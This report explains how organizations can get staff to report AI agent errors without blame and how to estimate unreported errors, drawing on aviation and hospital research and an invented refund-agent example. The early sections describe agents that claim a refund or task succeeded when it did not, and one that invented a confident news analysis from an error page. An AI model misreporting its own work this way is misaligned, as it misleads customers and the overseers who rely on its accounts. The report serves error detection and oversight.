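# Reporting AI deployment errors inside organizations without punishing the people who report them

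## AI deployment errors and the idea of reporting without blame

Error reporting means asking people who work with a system to record what goes wrong, so that someone can find the cause and change the system. Aviation and medicine have run reporting schemes for decades. Both fields found that people who expect punishment keep quiet, and both built schemes that protect people who report their own honest mistakes. Companies that use AI agents now face the same problem. An agent can make a mistake without triggering an alarm, and the employee who notices it may be the one who set up the agent, approved its output or was responsible for monitoring it.

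### What an AI agent is

An AI agent is an AI system that pursues a goal through many steps, using tools such as a browser, a database or a code editor. Most current agents run on a language model, the kind of model behind chatbots. The model reads the task, chooses an action, reads the result and chooses again. In *Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, Huo, Pan and Roychoudhury (2026) write that this loop can go on for dozens or hundreds of steps, and they call the record of it a trajectory. A plainer name is run log. It contains the agent's instructions, what it read, which tools it used and what it did.

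From here on, this report uses an invented example of a company that sells goods online and has an AI agent that handles 40,000 refund cases a month. The agent reads the customer's message, looks up the order, checks the refund policy, pays through the payment system and writes back to the customer. Small refunds go out with no human involved. For larger ones, a member of staff reads the agent's summary and approves or rejects the payment.

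### How an agent's errors differ from a crash

When an ordinary program breaks, it often stops and shows an error message. An AI agent can instead finish and deliver a wrong result in good prose. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (Advani, 2026) studied one version of this, which it calls false success, where the agent says it has finished the job but the database shows that it has not. One airline agent told a customer that a $686 refund had gone to their card when there was no record of one.

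Advani examined 9,876 simulated customer-service conversations, each graded automatically on the final state of the database. The agents failed in 1,730 of them, and in 616 of those failures, or 36%, the agent claimed success in its closing message. False success made up nearly half the failures in airline and retail tasks but only 3% in telecom tasks, where the simulated customer could check the result independently. Advani thinks this check may explain the gap, but only one domain had it, which isn't enough to confirm the explanation. These were benchmark tasks and the models are no longer the newest, so the 36% figure doesn't predict the rate at a particular company. The results do show that an agent's own account of a case is weak evidence that the case went well.

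Live systems fail in this way too. *When Errors Become Narratives* (Wu, 2026) documents in full 22 failures over eight weeks in a personal-assistant agent that had more than 4,000 automated tests. In one, a logging bug put a web error page into the model's input, and the model turned it into a confident news analysis about a crisis at the AI company Hugging Face. The failures lasted between 13 hours and 60 days before anyone dealt with them. A person looking at the output caught roughly 70% of them.

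Wu's last figure covers only failures that the automated checks had missed at first. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) cites a broader figure from an analysis of generative AI cloud services, where humans reported 38.3% of incidents even with professional monitoring in place.

The same case may also come out differently the second time. Language models usually pick their words with some randomness, and *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) explains that models hosted by a provider vary even at the setting that should remove it. Computers round decimal numbers, so the order in which they add them changes the last digits, and that order can depend on how many requests the provider is processing together. A tiny difference early on may lead the model to choose a different word, and then a different action.

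In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) measure consistency by running each task several times. If *p* is the share of runs that succeed, the task scores (2*p* − 1)², and the agent's score is the average over all tasks. An agent that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails. Success in half the runs gives 0, and success in eight out of ten gives 0.36. Their overall measure of reliability, which includes consistency, improved only slightly over two years of model releases, while accuracy rose faster.

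An AI agent's errors are easier to report when it always fails at the same thing, because anyone who doubts the report can run the case again and see the failure. If the agent fails only some of the time, a manager who repeats the case will often see it succeed, and the person who reported the error will look mistaken. The run log may then be the only proof of the error.

An agent's errors also multiply in a way that human slips mostly do not, because a bad instruction to an agent goes into every run. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that a flaw in training or in the developer's standing instructions can cause whole classes of incidents. Errors in ordinary automation already multiply this way. *Postmortem Culture*, a chapter of Google's workbook on reliability, describes a maintenance program that received an empty list of machines, treated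 it as "no filter", and within minutes erased the disks of every machine of one type, worldwide.

An AI agent can make the same error in many cases but not every time it runs, which makes the error hard to investigate. Suppose the refund company rewrites its policy on split deliveries, and the new wording causes the agent to refund the shipping fee twice in 10% of those cases. If 2,000 of the month's 40,000 cases involve split deliveries, about 200 customers get too much money. An employee who notices one of these errors and runs the case again has a 90% chance of seeing a correct refund, and might dismiss the error as a fluke. Most of the 200 refunds are probably also small enough that no employee ever sees them.

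### Errors, incidents and near misses

A deployment error is any wrong or unintended result from an AI system in real use, whether or not it caused harm. The cause could be the model, a badly worded policy, a broken tool or a person who approved a payment without reading the summary. An incident is a deployment error, or a chain of them, that caused harm. A near miss is an error that could have caused harm but did not, because of luck or because someone caught it.

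If the refund agent pays $4,000 on a $400 order and the customer keeps the money, that is an incident. If the approver sees the extra zero and rejects the payment, it is a near miss. A message that greets the customer by the wrong name is a deployment error, but usually neither an incident nor a near miss.

Other writers draw these distinctions differently. Sidhu and colleagues found that the AI Incident Database, a public collection, counts near harm as an incident, while the definition of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) covers only harm that has happened. They also leave open whether a recurring failure is one incident or many. A company could record the 200 double refunds as one incident or as 200, and its totals will mean very little unless it decides beforehand.

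An internal report goes to people in the same organization, who can open the run log and change the agent. Laws such as the EU's AI Act and California's SB 53 require reports to regulators only for a narrow set of serious events. Public databases collect news stories and voluntary submissions, but Ezell and colleagues note that these seldom include sensitive material such as the agent's written reasoning, which investigators often need. The double shipping refund would almost certainly reach neither a regulator nor a database. If nobody inside the company reports it, the error may continue for months.

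### Where the practice came from

On December 1, 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles Airport in Virginia after the crew misunderstood a clearance from air traffic control, and everyone on board died. Six weeks earlier, another airline's crew had made the same mistake in the same place and narrowly missed the mountain. That airline told its own pilots, but no system existed for warning pilots at other airlines. NASA's *50 Years of Turning Safety Reports Into Safer Skies* (2026) traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to this crash. The system opened on April 15, 1976, and was designed to be voluntary, confidential, non-punitive and independent. The Federal Aviation Administration pays for it, but NASA runs it because the regulator saw that its power to punish would discourage people from reporting, as the pilots' association AOPA recalls in *NASA seeks input on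 aviation safety program*. The system has received more than 2.3 million reports.

The Institute of Medicine's *To Err Is Human* (2000) pushed American hospitals toward reporting without blame. It estimated that medical errors killed between 44,000 and 98,000 people a year in the United States, and it blamed faulty systems more than individuals. The report's committee wanted two separate kinds of reporting because it thought accountability and learning were hard to serve at once. Hospitals would have to report deaths and serious injuries so that the public could hold them to account, while lesser errors and near misses would go into voluntary, confidential schemes meant for learning. The committee also described the aviation system, which refuses anonymous reports. In a confidential system, unlike an anonymous one, a few trusted people know who wrote the report and can ask follow-up questions.

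Morbidity and mortality conferences, where clinicians regularly meet to learn from deaths and complications, are much older. *The evolution of the surgery morbidity and mortality conference* (Russell, 2025) begins with Ernest Codman, a Boston surgeon who published his own small hospital's results, including the bad ones, and believed public shame would improve results at other hospitals. In 1915, at a meeting full of the city's medical establishment, he unveiled a cartoon mocking them. The audience booed, and he lost his post in the local medical society. The format that lasted came from Philadelphia in 1935, where anesthesiologists volunteered their own cases for discussion among colleagues. By 1983 the conference was part of the accreditation standards for American residency programs. Its tone has softened since then, but *The Morbidity and Mortality Conference*, a review of the practice,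 reports no definitive evidence that the conference achieves its aims.

Just culture is a policy of not punishing honest mistakes while still holding people to account for reckless or malicious acts. The psychologist James Reason set out the idea in 1997 as one part of a wider safety culture. A National Academies guide to incident reporting at airports summarizes the other parts: people know the risks, they report what goes wrong, and the organization changes in response. David Marx, an engineer and lawyer who came from aviation safety, brought the idea to hospital managers. In *Patient Safety and the “Just Culture”* (2001), he agreed that disciplining people for honest errors does little for safety, but he thought no organization could promise immunity for everything, since some mishaps involve drunkenness or malice. The practical question for him was where to draw the disciplinary line.

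Software companies took up the same thinking in the blameless postmortem, a written review that examines how the system allowed a failure instead of assigning guilt. Google's *Postmortem Culture*, the chapter in the company's first book on reliability, credits health care and avionics with the idea. At the online marketplace Etsy (2013), engineers who contributed to an outage give a detailed account of what they did, saw and assumed, without fear of punishment. Etsy reasons that the engineer who made the mistake knows more about it than anyone, and that a frightened engineer leaves out important details.

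### From trust to safety

These practices share the theory that people will report errors if they trust that they won't lose their jobs for being honest, that their reports will show what caused the errors, and that fixing those causes will prevent harm. According to Etsy, punishing an engineer reduces trust, so engineers stop volunteering details, managers know less about how the work gets done, and the next failure becomes more likely.

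The theory is attractive, and much of it is common sense, but each step can fail. The following sections test the steps in turn. Even people who trust the process can't report an error that nobody saw, and an AI agent hides its error when it announces a refund it never made. In hospitals, too, the number of reports depended on more than the rules. According to the Institute of Medicine, Colorado's program for reporting harm to patients received 17 reports in its first two years and more than 1,000 ten years later. It would be risky to read that increase as a rise in harm.

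Reports may also fail to show causes. When the Institute interviewed 13 states with reporting programs, it found that few combined their reports to look for trends. Many lacked the money for more analysis, and several complained that hospitals' reports were too thin or too inconsistent to use. An AI agent's run log could make causes easier to identify than they were from hospital reports, provided the company keeps the log and someone has time to read it.

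Knowing about a problem doesn't guarantee that it gets fixed. By 1999 the aviation reporting system had been issuing warnings about problems with aircraft call signs for its entire 23-year history, but no agency had found a permanent solution, and the system had no power to order one. A company that runs its own AI agent can order a fix, though it may well give other work priority.

It is hardest to check whether repairs prevent harm. Google's engineers say that when a similar outage occurred three years after the disk erasure, the fixes from the first postmortem greatly limited the damage. This is a single case, reported by the people who made the fixes. NASA's system has issued more than 8,150 safety alerts over half a century, but NASA says the number of accidents the system has prevented is unknowable.

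## How to estimate how many errors go unreported

If the refund company's staff report 60 errors in a month, the company still doesn't know how often its agent fails, because there may have been 70 errors or 2,000. Hospitals have the same problem. *Incident reporting systems* (Hewitt, Chreim and Forster, 2016) repeats the researcher K. G. Shojania's complaint that incident reports have no denominator, so a hospital can't turn a count of reports into a rate.

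The company needs to know its capture rate, the share of all errors that its reporting system records. To estimate it, someone has to look for errors without relying on reports, then compare the number found with the number reported. Hospitals do this by reading patient records, and a company can do it by reading run logs.

### Two national studies of American hospitals

The inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG) has measured hospitals' capture rate twice. Its 2012 report, *Hospital Incident Reporting Systems Do Not Capture Most Patient Harm*, used a random sample of 780 patients who left hospital in October 2008 and were on Medicare, the federal insurance program that mainly covers older people. Nurses and medical coders screened the records for signs of harm, then physicians reviewed the 420 flagged cases and identified 302 harm events. The investigators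 described each event to the hospital concerned and asked whether its incident reporting system had recorded it. They got answers from 189 hospitals about 293 events.

All 189 hospitals had a system meant to record every kind of harm, but those systems captured only 40 of the 293 events, or 14% (95% interval 10% to 18%). Reporting was no better for serious harm, as staff reported 2 of the 18 events that killed a patient or left a permanent disability.

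Hospital administrators told the investigators why they thought staff had stayed silent. For 62% of all events, staff probably didn't see anything to report, often because nobody had made a visible mistake or because the harm was a known side effect. Another 25% were events that staff usually report, and the administrators suspected that staff had lacked time or assumed a colleague would do it. If staff had reported all of that 25%, the capture rate would have been 38%. Training seems to matter, since staff reported all five falls that injured a patient but only 1 of 17 events related to catheters. The administrators did not mention fear of punishment, but they were guessing about two years later, and a nurse who kept quiet out of fear would be unlikely to have told them.

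The inspector general repeated the exercise with patients who left hospital in October 2018. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, published in 2025, identified 299 harm events among 770 patients, and 154 hospitals answered questions about 266 of those events. The hospitals had missed 49% of the 266. For another 16%, according to Fierce Healthcare's *More than half of patient harm events missed by hospital surveillance systems*, the investigators couldn't tell whether the hospitals had captured them. That leaves 94 events, or 35%, that hospitals definitely captured, though the capture rate could be as high as 51% if they also captured all the unclear ones.

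| | 2012 study | 2025 study |
|---|---|---|
| Patients left hospital in | October 2008 | October 2018 |
| Events with an answer from the hospital | 293 | 266 |
| What counted as capture | A record in an incident reporting system | A record in an incident reporting or other surveillance system |
| Captured | 14% | 35% |
| Missed | 86% | 49% |
| Unclear | – | 16% |
| Captured events that hospitals investigated | 28 of 40 | 17 of the 48 with enough information |
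| Captured events that led to changes | 5 of 40 | 11 of the same 48 |

The reasons for the misses had changed little. TechTarget's *Half of patient safety events, patient harms go unreported* gives each reason's share of the missed events. Staff did not consider 46% to be harm, and they found 20% hard to distinguish from the patient's illness. Another 16% were of a kind the hospital did not normally record (18% according to Fierce Healthcare). Hospitals conceded that they should have captured 8%, and 4% came to light only after the patient had gone home. According to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*, several hospitals required a report only after serious injury or death.

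Much of the gap therefore comes from a disagreement about what counts as harm. The inspector general counted any undesirable clinical outcome of care, "regardless of preventability, severity or cause" (quoted in BenefitsPRO, 2025). A hospital with a narrower definition could record everything it considers harm and still miss many of the events the inspector general counted. The refund company would have the same problem if its log reviewers counted every message with a wrong name while its staff believed they should report only wrong payments. It has to give both groups the same definition before it compares their counts.

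### Did hospital staff start to report more?

HHS OIG's *Hospitals Reported Few Captured Patient Harm Events to CMS and States* (2025) says the drop in the share of missed events from 86% to 49% "suggests improvement". It may well be an improvement, but probably not in how much staff report, because the two figures come from studies that counted different things.

The 2012 study covered only incident reporting systems, including specialized ones such as infection logs. It treated record review as a separate method of detection. The 2025 study also counted events as captured if hospitals had found them by reviewing records or through software that monitors patients' data in real time and raises alerts. According to Fierce Healthcare, record review flagged 54% of the 94 captured events and real-time monitoring flagged 40%.

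Without the events from record review, about 43 of the 266 remain, or 16%, which is hardly more than the 14% of 2012. The comparison is rough because staff may also have reported some of the events that record review found, and the hospitals were answering about five years after the events instead of two. Still, the figures suggest that hospitals got better at searching for harm while their staff reported about as little as before. A company should likewise count its monitor's findings separately from its staff's reports, because otherwise a new monitor will look like a sudden improvement in the reporting culture.

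Even when an organization captures an event, it may not act on it. When hospitals in the 2025 study chose not to investigate, they said that nobody could have prevented the harm, that they had found and fixed the cause at once, or that the event was an expected complication. They gave much the same reasons for not recording events.

### Other comparisons of staff reports with patient records

A Dutch study found even fewer reports. In *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011) started with 498 adverse events that trained reviewers had identified in 5,375 patient records from 14 hospitals. They looked for each event in staff incident reports, patients' informal and formal complaints, and legal claims. They found only 18 events (3.6%) in any of these sources. Staff had reported 10 of the 498 (2%).

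The staff had filed 353 incident reports about patients in the sample, but only 12 matched an adverse event that the reviewers had found. Staff often report departures from procedure, most of which do no lasting harm. A hospital can therefore collect many reports of near misses while capturing 2% of its harm events. A low capture rate means that reporting is incomplete, but the reports can still be useful.

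The Dutch researchers also had to match reports to adverse events by content. They found 83 reports about patients who had suffered an adverse event, but many concerned something else, such as a relative's complaint about how the doctors communicated. Only 18 of those patients' 70 adverse events had a report that matched in substance, so matching by patient alone would have greatly overstated the capture rate. The researchers also had to set aside 1,236 reports, some because no patient was named. A company can avoid most of this work if every report includes the identifier of the run log.

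According to Hewitt and colleagues, Blais and colleagues compared hospital charts in Canada with an incident reporting system and found that the system contained 15% of the incidents in the charts. *Estonian adverse events study for multimorbid patients using Estonian Trigger Tool* (Kannukene, Orrego and colleagues, 2023) cites a 2016 review by Hibbert and colleagues, which found that voluntary reports amount to about 4% of what a structured search of records finds.

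These estimates range from 2% to 15%, and part of the spread must come from differences in definitions and matching rules. In all of them, staff reports miss most of the harm that a careful reader can find in the records. A company can't use any of these estimates as its own figure, because hospitals measured harm to patients, while many deployment errors hurt nobody, and a company's staff may never see most of the agent's work.

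### How to find errors without waiting for reports

The most thorough method is full record review, in which a trained person reads the whole record and decides whether something went wrong. Researchers usually treat it as the standard for judging other methods. It is slow and expensive, so hospitals seldom use it for every patient.

Random sampling makes the work manageable. Reviewers read a small number of records, chosen so that every record has the same chance of selection, and scale up the result. They can spread the reading over time. Rutberg, Borgstedt Risberg and colleagues reviewed 20 random records every month for four years at a 650-bed Swedish university hospital (*Characterisations of adverse events detected in a university hospital*, 2014).

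A trigger tool is a list of clues, called triggers, that something may have gone wrong, such as an abnormal laboratory value or a blood transfusion. The best-known version, the Global Trigger Tool from the Institute for Healthcare Improvement, contains 47 to 55 triggers, according to *Evaluation of Global trigger tool as a medication safety tool*. Reviewers work in two stages. In the Estonian protocol by Kannukene and colleagues, a nurse spends at most 20 minutes on each record looking for triggers. A physician then reads the records that contain any and decides whether the patient was harmed.

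The physician's review is essential because most triggers are false alarms. *Assessing the development and implementation of the Global Trigger Tool method* reports that in Sicily, where 44 public hospitals adopted the method, reviewers found at least one trigger in 37.9% of 14,706 records but an adverse event in only 6.6%. Counting triggers as harm would have overstated the number of affected patients almost sixfold.

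For the refund agent, triggers might include a refund larger than the order, two refunds on one order, or a customer who writes again within a week. Software can search all 40,000 logs for these in minutes, but triggers find only the kinds of error their designers thought of. Suppose 2,000 logs contain a trigger, and one in every 100 of the other 38,000 contains an error. A company that reads only the flagged logs will miss those 380 errors. To check for this, the Estonian team planned to have physicians read 90 charts in full, without knowing the trigger results, and count what the triggers had missed. A company can do the same with a random batch of logs.

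Reviewers make mistakes too. Kannukene and colleagues cite a systematic review in which users of the Global Trigger Tool agreed on 83% to 94% of their judgments. The average kappa was 0.65, on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. That is respectable but leaves many disputed cases.

Run logs have one advantage over hospital charts, because software records every step, including those a busy person would forget to write down. But a log may not show what happened in the outside world. In Advani's case of the false airline refund, the conversation alone would have looked fine, so a reviewer of refund cases has to check the payment system as well as the log.

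### A worked estimate for the refund agent

The company draws 400 run logs at random from the month's 40,000 and has reviewers check each one against the order, the policy and the payment record. They find errors in 8. The error rate in the sample is 8/400, or 2%, so the estimate for the month is

40,000 × 8 / 400 = 800 errors.

With 60 reports from staff, the capture rate is 60/800, or 7.5%.

Eight errors is a small count, and another random sample might have contained 5 or 12. The Wilson method, a common formula for the uncertainty of a proportion, gives a 95% interval for the error rate of roughly 1.0% to 3.9%. That means between 410 and 1,560 errors in the month, and a capture rate between about 4% and 15%. The company can say with some confidence only that staff report fewer than one error in six.

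Reading more logs narrows the interval, but reviewers have to read about four times as many to halve its width. If they read 1,600 logs and found 32 errors, the estimate would still be 800 and the interval would shrink to roughly 570 to 1,120.

The calculation divides one total by another, whereas the inspector general checked whether the hospital had a record of each known event. Tracing events individually is more direct, but it needs far more than the eight errors in this sample. If the true capture rate is 7.5%, there is a better than even chance that staff reported none of the eight, and the company would estimate the rate at zero. Dividing totals avoids this problem if the 60 reports describe 60 different, genuine errors from the same month. The company should therefore check that the reported errors are genuine, remove duplicates and file each error under the date of the run, not the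 date of the report.

Because errors are rare, even a few mistakes by reviewers can noticeably change the estimate. If the reviewers overlook one error in five, the 8 they found imply 10 in the sample, and the month's estimated total rises to 1,000. False alarms distort the estimate more. A reviewer who wrongly marks just 1% of correct runs as errors will add about four false errors to a sample of 400, which could be half of all the errors found. Having a second person confirm each suspected error, as physicians do in hospital reviews, takes little work when there are so few.

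A random sample is also poor at finding rare errors. Suppose the agent pays out ten times the right amount in five cases a month. A sample of 400 logs has about a 5% chance of including any of them. If reviewers find no errors of a certain kind in 400 logs, the month could still contain as many as 300. For rare and expensive errors, the company needs triggers that search every log.

### A second estimate from two overlapping lists

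Capture-recapture doesn't require a random sample. Biologists use it to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them and put them back, then catch a second batch and see how many are marked. If a quarter of the second batch is marked, the first batch was probably about a quarter of all the fish.

Suppose the refund company also runs a monitor, a program that checks the agent's work and flags suspicious cases. In the same month people confirm 200 of its flags as real errors, and 15 of those are among the 60 that staff reported. The monitor has therefore found 15 of the 60 reported errors, or 25%. If it finds 25% of all errors, its 200 are a quarter of the total:

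60 × 200 / 15 = 800 errors.

The two lists together contain 245 different errors (60 + 200 − 15), so about 555 escaped both the staff and the monitor. Because the estimate depends on an overlap of only 15, chance alone could put the total number of errors anywhere between roughly 540 and 1,270.

A bigger problem than chance is that the calculation assumes the monitor is no more likely to flag an error that staff report than any other error. In practice, staff and the monitor tend to catch the same obvious errors. Both are likely to catch a $4,000 refund on a $400 order, but both may miss a refund based on a misreading of one policy clause. The monitor then catches a larger share of the reported errors than of the rest, so the overlap is too large, and dividing by it makes the estimated total too low.

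Suppose the agent made 1,550 errors, 250 obvious and 1,300 subtle. Staff report 50 of the obvious ones and 10 of the subtle ones. The monitor finds 70 of the obvious ones (28%) and 130 of the subtle ones (10%). On average, the two lists will then share 14 obvious errors and 1 subtle error. The company sees the same figures as before, with 60 errors reported by staff, 200 found by the monitor and 15 on both lists, so it again calculates a total of 800, which leaves out almost half the errors. The log sample couldn't rule this out either, because its interval runs up to 1,560.

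The formula can also overestimate. If staff see only the large refunds that need approval, and the monitor checks mostly the small ones that go out automatically, the lists will hardly overlap. With 3 shared errors instead of 15, the formula gives 4,000.

One remedy is to estimate each kind of error separately and add the results. In the example this gives the right answer, 250 obvious errors plus 1,300 subtle ones. But the estimate for subtle errors depends on a single shared error. With two shared errors it would be 650, and with none the formula gives no answer.

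The random sample is the better basis for the estimate, because its result doesn't depend on which errors staff or the monitor tend to catch. Capture-recapture is a useful check that takes little extra work, since it uses lists the company already has. When staff and the monitor both tend to catch the obvious errors, the company should treat the capture-recapture estimate as a likely minimum.

### Using the capture rate

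Suppose reports rise from 60 to 90 the next month. Staff may have become more willing to report, or the agent may be making more errors. Ten of the 34 hospital administrators whom HHS OIG interviewed for the 2012 study said their data could be hard to interpret for reasons like this. A new sample of logs can help show which happened. If the estimate is again about 800 errors, the capture rate has risen from 7.5% to 11%. If it is 1,200, the rate is still 7.5%. With 400 logs a month, the intervals are too wide to distinguish these estimates, so the company would need to read several thousand logs or pool several months before comparing.

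The company can learn what is wrong even with a capture rate of 7.5%, because it needs only one report for each cause. If every error has the same 7.5% chance of being reported, a fault that produces 200 errors in a month will almost certainly be reported at least once, while one that produces five has only about a one in three chance.

Errors don't all have the same chance of being reported, however. Employees never see most of the double shipping refunds, so nearly all 200 could go unreported even if the people who approve large refunds report every error they see. The company should estimate the capture rate separately for cases that staff check and cases that go out automatically. A low rate among checked cases means that staff are overlooking errors or not reporting the ones they notice, while a low rate among automatic cases may only mean that nobody checked them.

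## Why people do not report errors, and what AI adds

Hospitals have asked their staff for decades why they don't report errors, and the answers fall into four groups: people fear punishment or a damaged reputation, doubt that a report will change anything, lack the time to write one, or don't regard what happened as an error. It helps to know which reason matters most, because a promise not to punish anyone will do little if the main obstacle is a form that takes twenty minutes to fill in.

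### What hospital staff give as their reasons

Two surveys asked each respondent about several reasons for not reporting errors. *Nationwide survey on Japanese residents’ experience with and barriers to incident reporting* covers about 5,800 doctors in training, and *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting* covers 211 people who work in cancer care.

| Cause of silence | Japanese residents | Oncology staff |
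|---|---|---|
| Fear | 6.3% feel they will be punished | 60.7% don't want to get into trouble |
| Doubt that anything will change | 6.6% expect no improvement | 30.3% think reports contribute little to the quality of care |
| Time | 45.1% say reporting takes time | 33.6% say the form takes too long and they have no time |
| Not seeing an error | 32.5% don't know the criteria for reporting | – |

Fear was almost ten times as common among the oncology staff. Part of the gap may come from the survey wording, since hardly anyone wants to get into trouble. But 49.3% of the oncology staff also worried specifically about disciplinary action and 59.2% about legal action, so the two groups probably did differ. A company therefore can't use another organization's survey to rank the causes among its own staff.

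Other studies also found fear of reporting, often in places with a strict hierarchy. In *Awareness of reporting practices and barriers to incident reporting among nurses*, the main barriers among 308 Jordanian nurses were worry about discipline, fear of blame and forgetting to write the report. These nurses scored high on awareness of incident reporting, so more training on how to report might not have helped much. In *Barriers to Incident Reporting by Physicians*, a survey of American surgeons, 26 of 39 felt that a report "writes up" the person, not the problem. Only a third of the surgeons invited responded.

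Doubt often comes from a lack of feedback. A South African doctor quoted in *Policy implementers’ perspectives of the implementation of the national guidelines* complained of filling in forms when "we don’t even know what happens to them". In *Medication Errors in Secondary Care Hospitals in Kuwait*, 77.4% of staff had filed no report in the past year, and 31.3% said that lack of feedback discouraged them. About two thirds of the American surgeons complained of poor feedback, yet most believed that their superiors acted on reports. A hospital that fixes a problem can still discourage further reports if it doesn't tell the person who reported it.

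The Japanese residents who had filed a report were more likely than those who had not to complain about the time reporting takes (52% against 39%), the lack of feedback (13% against 7%) and the lack of improvement (8% against 5%). The survey can't prove that reporting caused these opinions, but some people may file one report, find it slow and pointless, and not file another.

Time was also the biggest barrier to reporting in focus groups with 52 employees of an English mental health trust, included in the review *How Were Patient Safety Incidents Responded to, Investigated, and Learned From*. The employees disliked having to retype information the trust already held in other systems. Many also believed the main purpose of a report was to find someone to blame, so one person can have several reasons not to report.

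The fourth cause is the hardest to measure with a survey, because people can't explain why they didn't report an error they never noticed. Surveys therefore tend to overstate the importance of fear and lack of time. When the inspector general asked hospital administrators why known harm events had gone unreported, they gave this cause most often, partly because of narrow definitions of harm. Some people notice an error but consider it too small to report. *Experiences and Perceptions of Registered Nurses Who Work in Acute Care* describes a survey of 229 Jordanian nurses in which about half thought a medication error should be reported only if it was "serious".

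Doctors and nurses differ most over minor events. According to the review *Factors that influence the recognition, reporting and resolution of incidents*, nurses in one survey were three times as likely as doctors to report an event that did no harm. In an Australian survey, more than half of the doctors thought the form took too long or the incident was too trivial to report, as did more than 40% of the nurses. Nurses knew the reporting procedure better than doctors in two surveys and about as well in two others. A company might find a similar split between the staff who approve refunds and the engineers who maintain the agent, so it should ask both groups.

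### Edmondson's study of eight hospital units

Amy Edmondson, a Harvard researcher, set out in the 1990s to test whether well-led hospital units make fewer drug errors. Psych Safety's *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done* summarizes her 1996 paper of the same name. She studied eight units randomly selected from two urban teaching hospitals. For six months, trained investigators looked for drug errors by reading charts and visiting the units every day, and by collecting confidential reports from staff. The units' rates ranged from 2.3 to 23.7 errors per thousand patient days, counting both errors that harmed a patient and errors that could have.

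Edmondson separately sent 289 nurses, doctors and pharmacists a questionnaire about leadership and teamwork, and 159 replied. A second researcher, who had seen neither the error counts nor the questionnaires, observed each unit, interviewed its staff and ranked the eight units by how openly people discussed mistakes.

The better-led units had more errors, though she had expected them to have fewer. She measured this with a rank correlation, which is 1 when two rankings match exactly and around 0 when they are unrelated. The error rate had a correlation of 0.74 with both the nurse manager's coaching and the quality of relationships in the unit, and 0.76 with how well members thought the unit performed.

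Edmondson tested whether the relationship arose because the best teams got the sickest patients. When she adjusted for the severity of illness, it became slightly stronger. She concluded that the detected error rate depends on both how many errors people make and how willing they are to report them, and that willingness may matter more when errors have serious consequences.

Her data offer some support for this. Coaching correlated at 0.79 with errors known only from voluntary reports, compared with 0.31 for errors that chart review also found. If good managers' units had simply made more mistakes, the charts should have shown the same pattern as the reports. The second researcher's ranking of units by openness was also close to their ranking by error rate, with one unit clearly out of place.

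The interviews suggest how a manager can discourage staff from reporting errors. Harvard Magazine's *Secret Errors Kill* quotes a nurse from a punitive unit who "was made to feel like a two-year-old who had been bad". Managers in the open units often wore scrubs instead of business suits and talked with their staff about their own mistakes.

This famous study covered only eight units, so one or two unusual ones could change a correlation a lot, and the difference between 0.79 and 0.31 could easily be chance. The questionnaire's score for willingness to report had a correlation of only 0.55 with the error rate, which was not statistically significant. Nobody knew the true number of errors, and Edmondson wrote that researchers usually can't separate the true number from the number detected. She suspected that open units also make fewer errors, but said her data couldn't support that directly.

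For *The Impact of Safety Organizing, Trusted Leadership, and Care Pathways*, Vogus and Sutcliffe (2007) surveyed 1,033 nurses in 78 units of ten American Catholic hospitals, then counted the medication errors that staff reported over the next six months. They measured trust in the manager separately from what they call safety organizing, which includes discussing errors and questioning the usual way of working. Their coefficients imply that, other things being equal, a unit one standard deviation above average on trust reported about 16% more errors, while a unit equally far above average on safety organizing reported about 11% fewer.

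Vogus and Sutcliffe think good safety practice reduces errors, and they note that nurse managers gave lower safety ratings to units with more reported errors. They also warn that their counts of reports aren't error rates. Together, the two studies suggest that trust raises the number of reports, while good practice may lower the number of errors to report. A refund team may therefore file very few reports because it is careful or because its members are afraid to report errors.

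### The person nearest to the agent

A nurse who reports giving the wrong drug is often reporting their own mistake. An employee who reports an AI agent's error may have to do the same, even if the agent did most of the work. Suppose the refund agent misreads a $400 order and writes in its summary that the customer paid $4,000. The approver trusts the summary and approves the refund. The company's records now show the approver's name beside the payment, so the approver can't report the agent's error without drawing attention to their own part in it.

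Madeleine Clare Elish, an anthropologist who studies automation, calls this position a moral crumple zone. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that in a highly automated system, the nearest human absorbs the blame, even with little control over what the machine did, and this protects the technology's reputation. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the crash of Air France Flight 447. The idea comes from case studies, so it doesn't show how often this happens, but it describes the approver's problem well. When a company adds a human approver to make an agent safer, that person may be blamed for the agent's errors and so has a reason to hide them.

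The opposite problem arises if people hold the agent responsible for the error. *Putting AI on the Org Chart* (Wiles, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment on how managers divide responsibility. Three of the study's four authors work at the BCG Henderson Institute, part of Boston Consulting Group, which advises companies on adopting AI. The researchers surveyed 1,261 managers in human resources and finance, and 813 later completed the experiment and passed an attention check. Each had 20 minutes to review up to five documents containing deliberate errors. The researchers told some managers that an AI tool had drafted the documents, others that an AI employee named ALEX-3 had, and the rest that a human employee named Alex had. The managers then divided 100 points of responsibility for the documents among themselves, their team, the AI system and others.

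Managers who thought they were using a tool assigned most of the responsibility to themselves as the people doing the checking, giving themselves 59 points on average and the AI 14. Calling the AI an employee made no significant difference on average to any main outcome. It did make a difference among the 23% of surveyed managers whose organizations list AI agents on their organization charts. When the AI was called an employee, managers in that group assigned about 9 fewer points of responsibility to themselves and about 8 more to the AI. They also scored about 16% lower at finding errors and asked for another person's review more often (up 22 percentage points from 50%).

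The result for this subgroup comes from perhaps 190 people divided among three conditions, so it is less certain than some coverage suggests. Fortune (2026), for example, wrote that putting agents on organization charts is making employees "worse at their jobs". The experiment also didn't measure whether anyone would report an error, but it suggests that people feel less responsible for an AI agent's work when the company treats the agent as a colleague. They may then assume that someone else should report its errors. In *Adding AI to the Org Chart*, Krass writes that one manager interviewed for the study described colleagues asking why "Kevin", their AI agent, had made a mistake.

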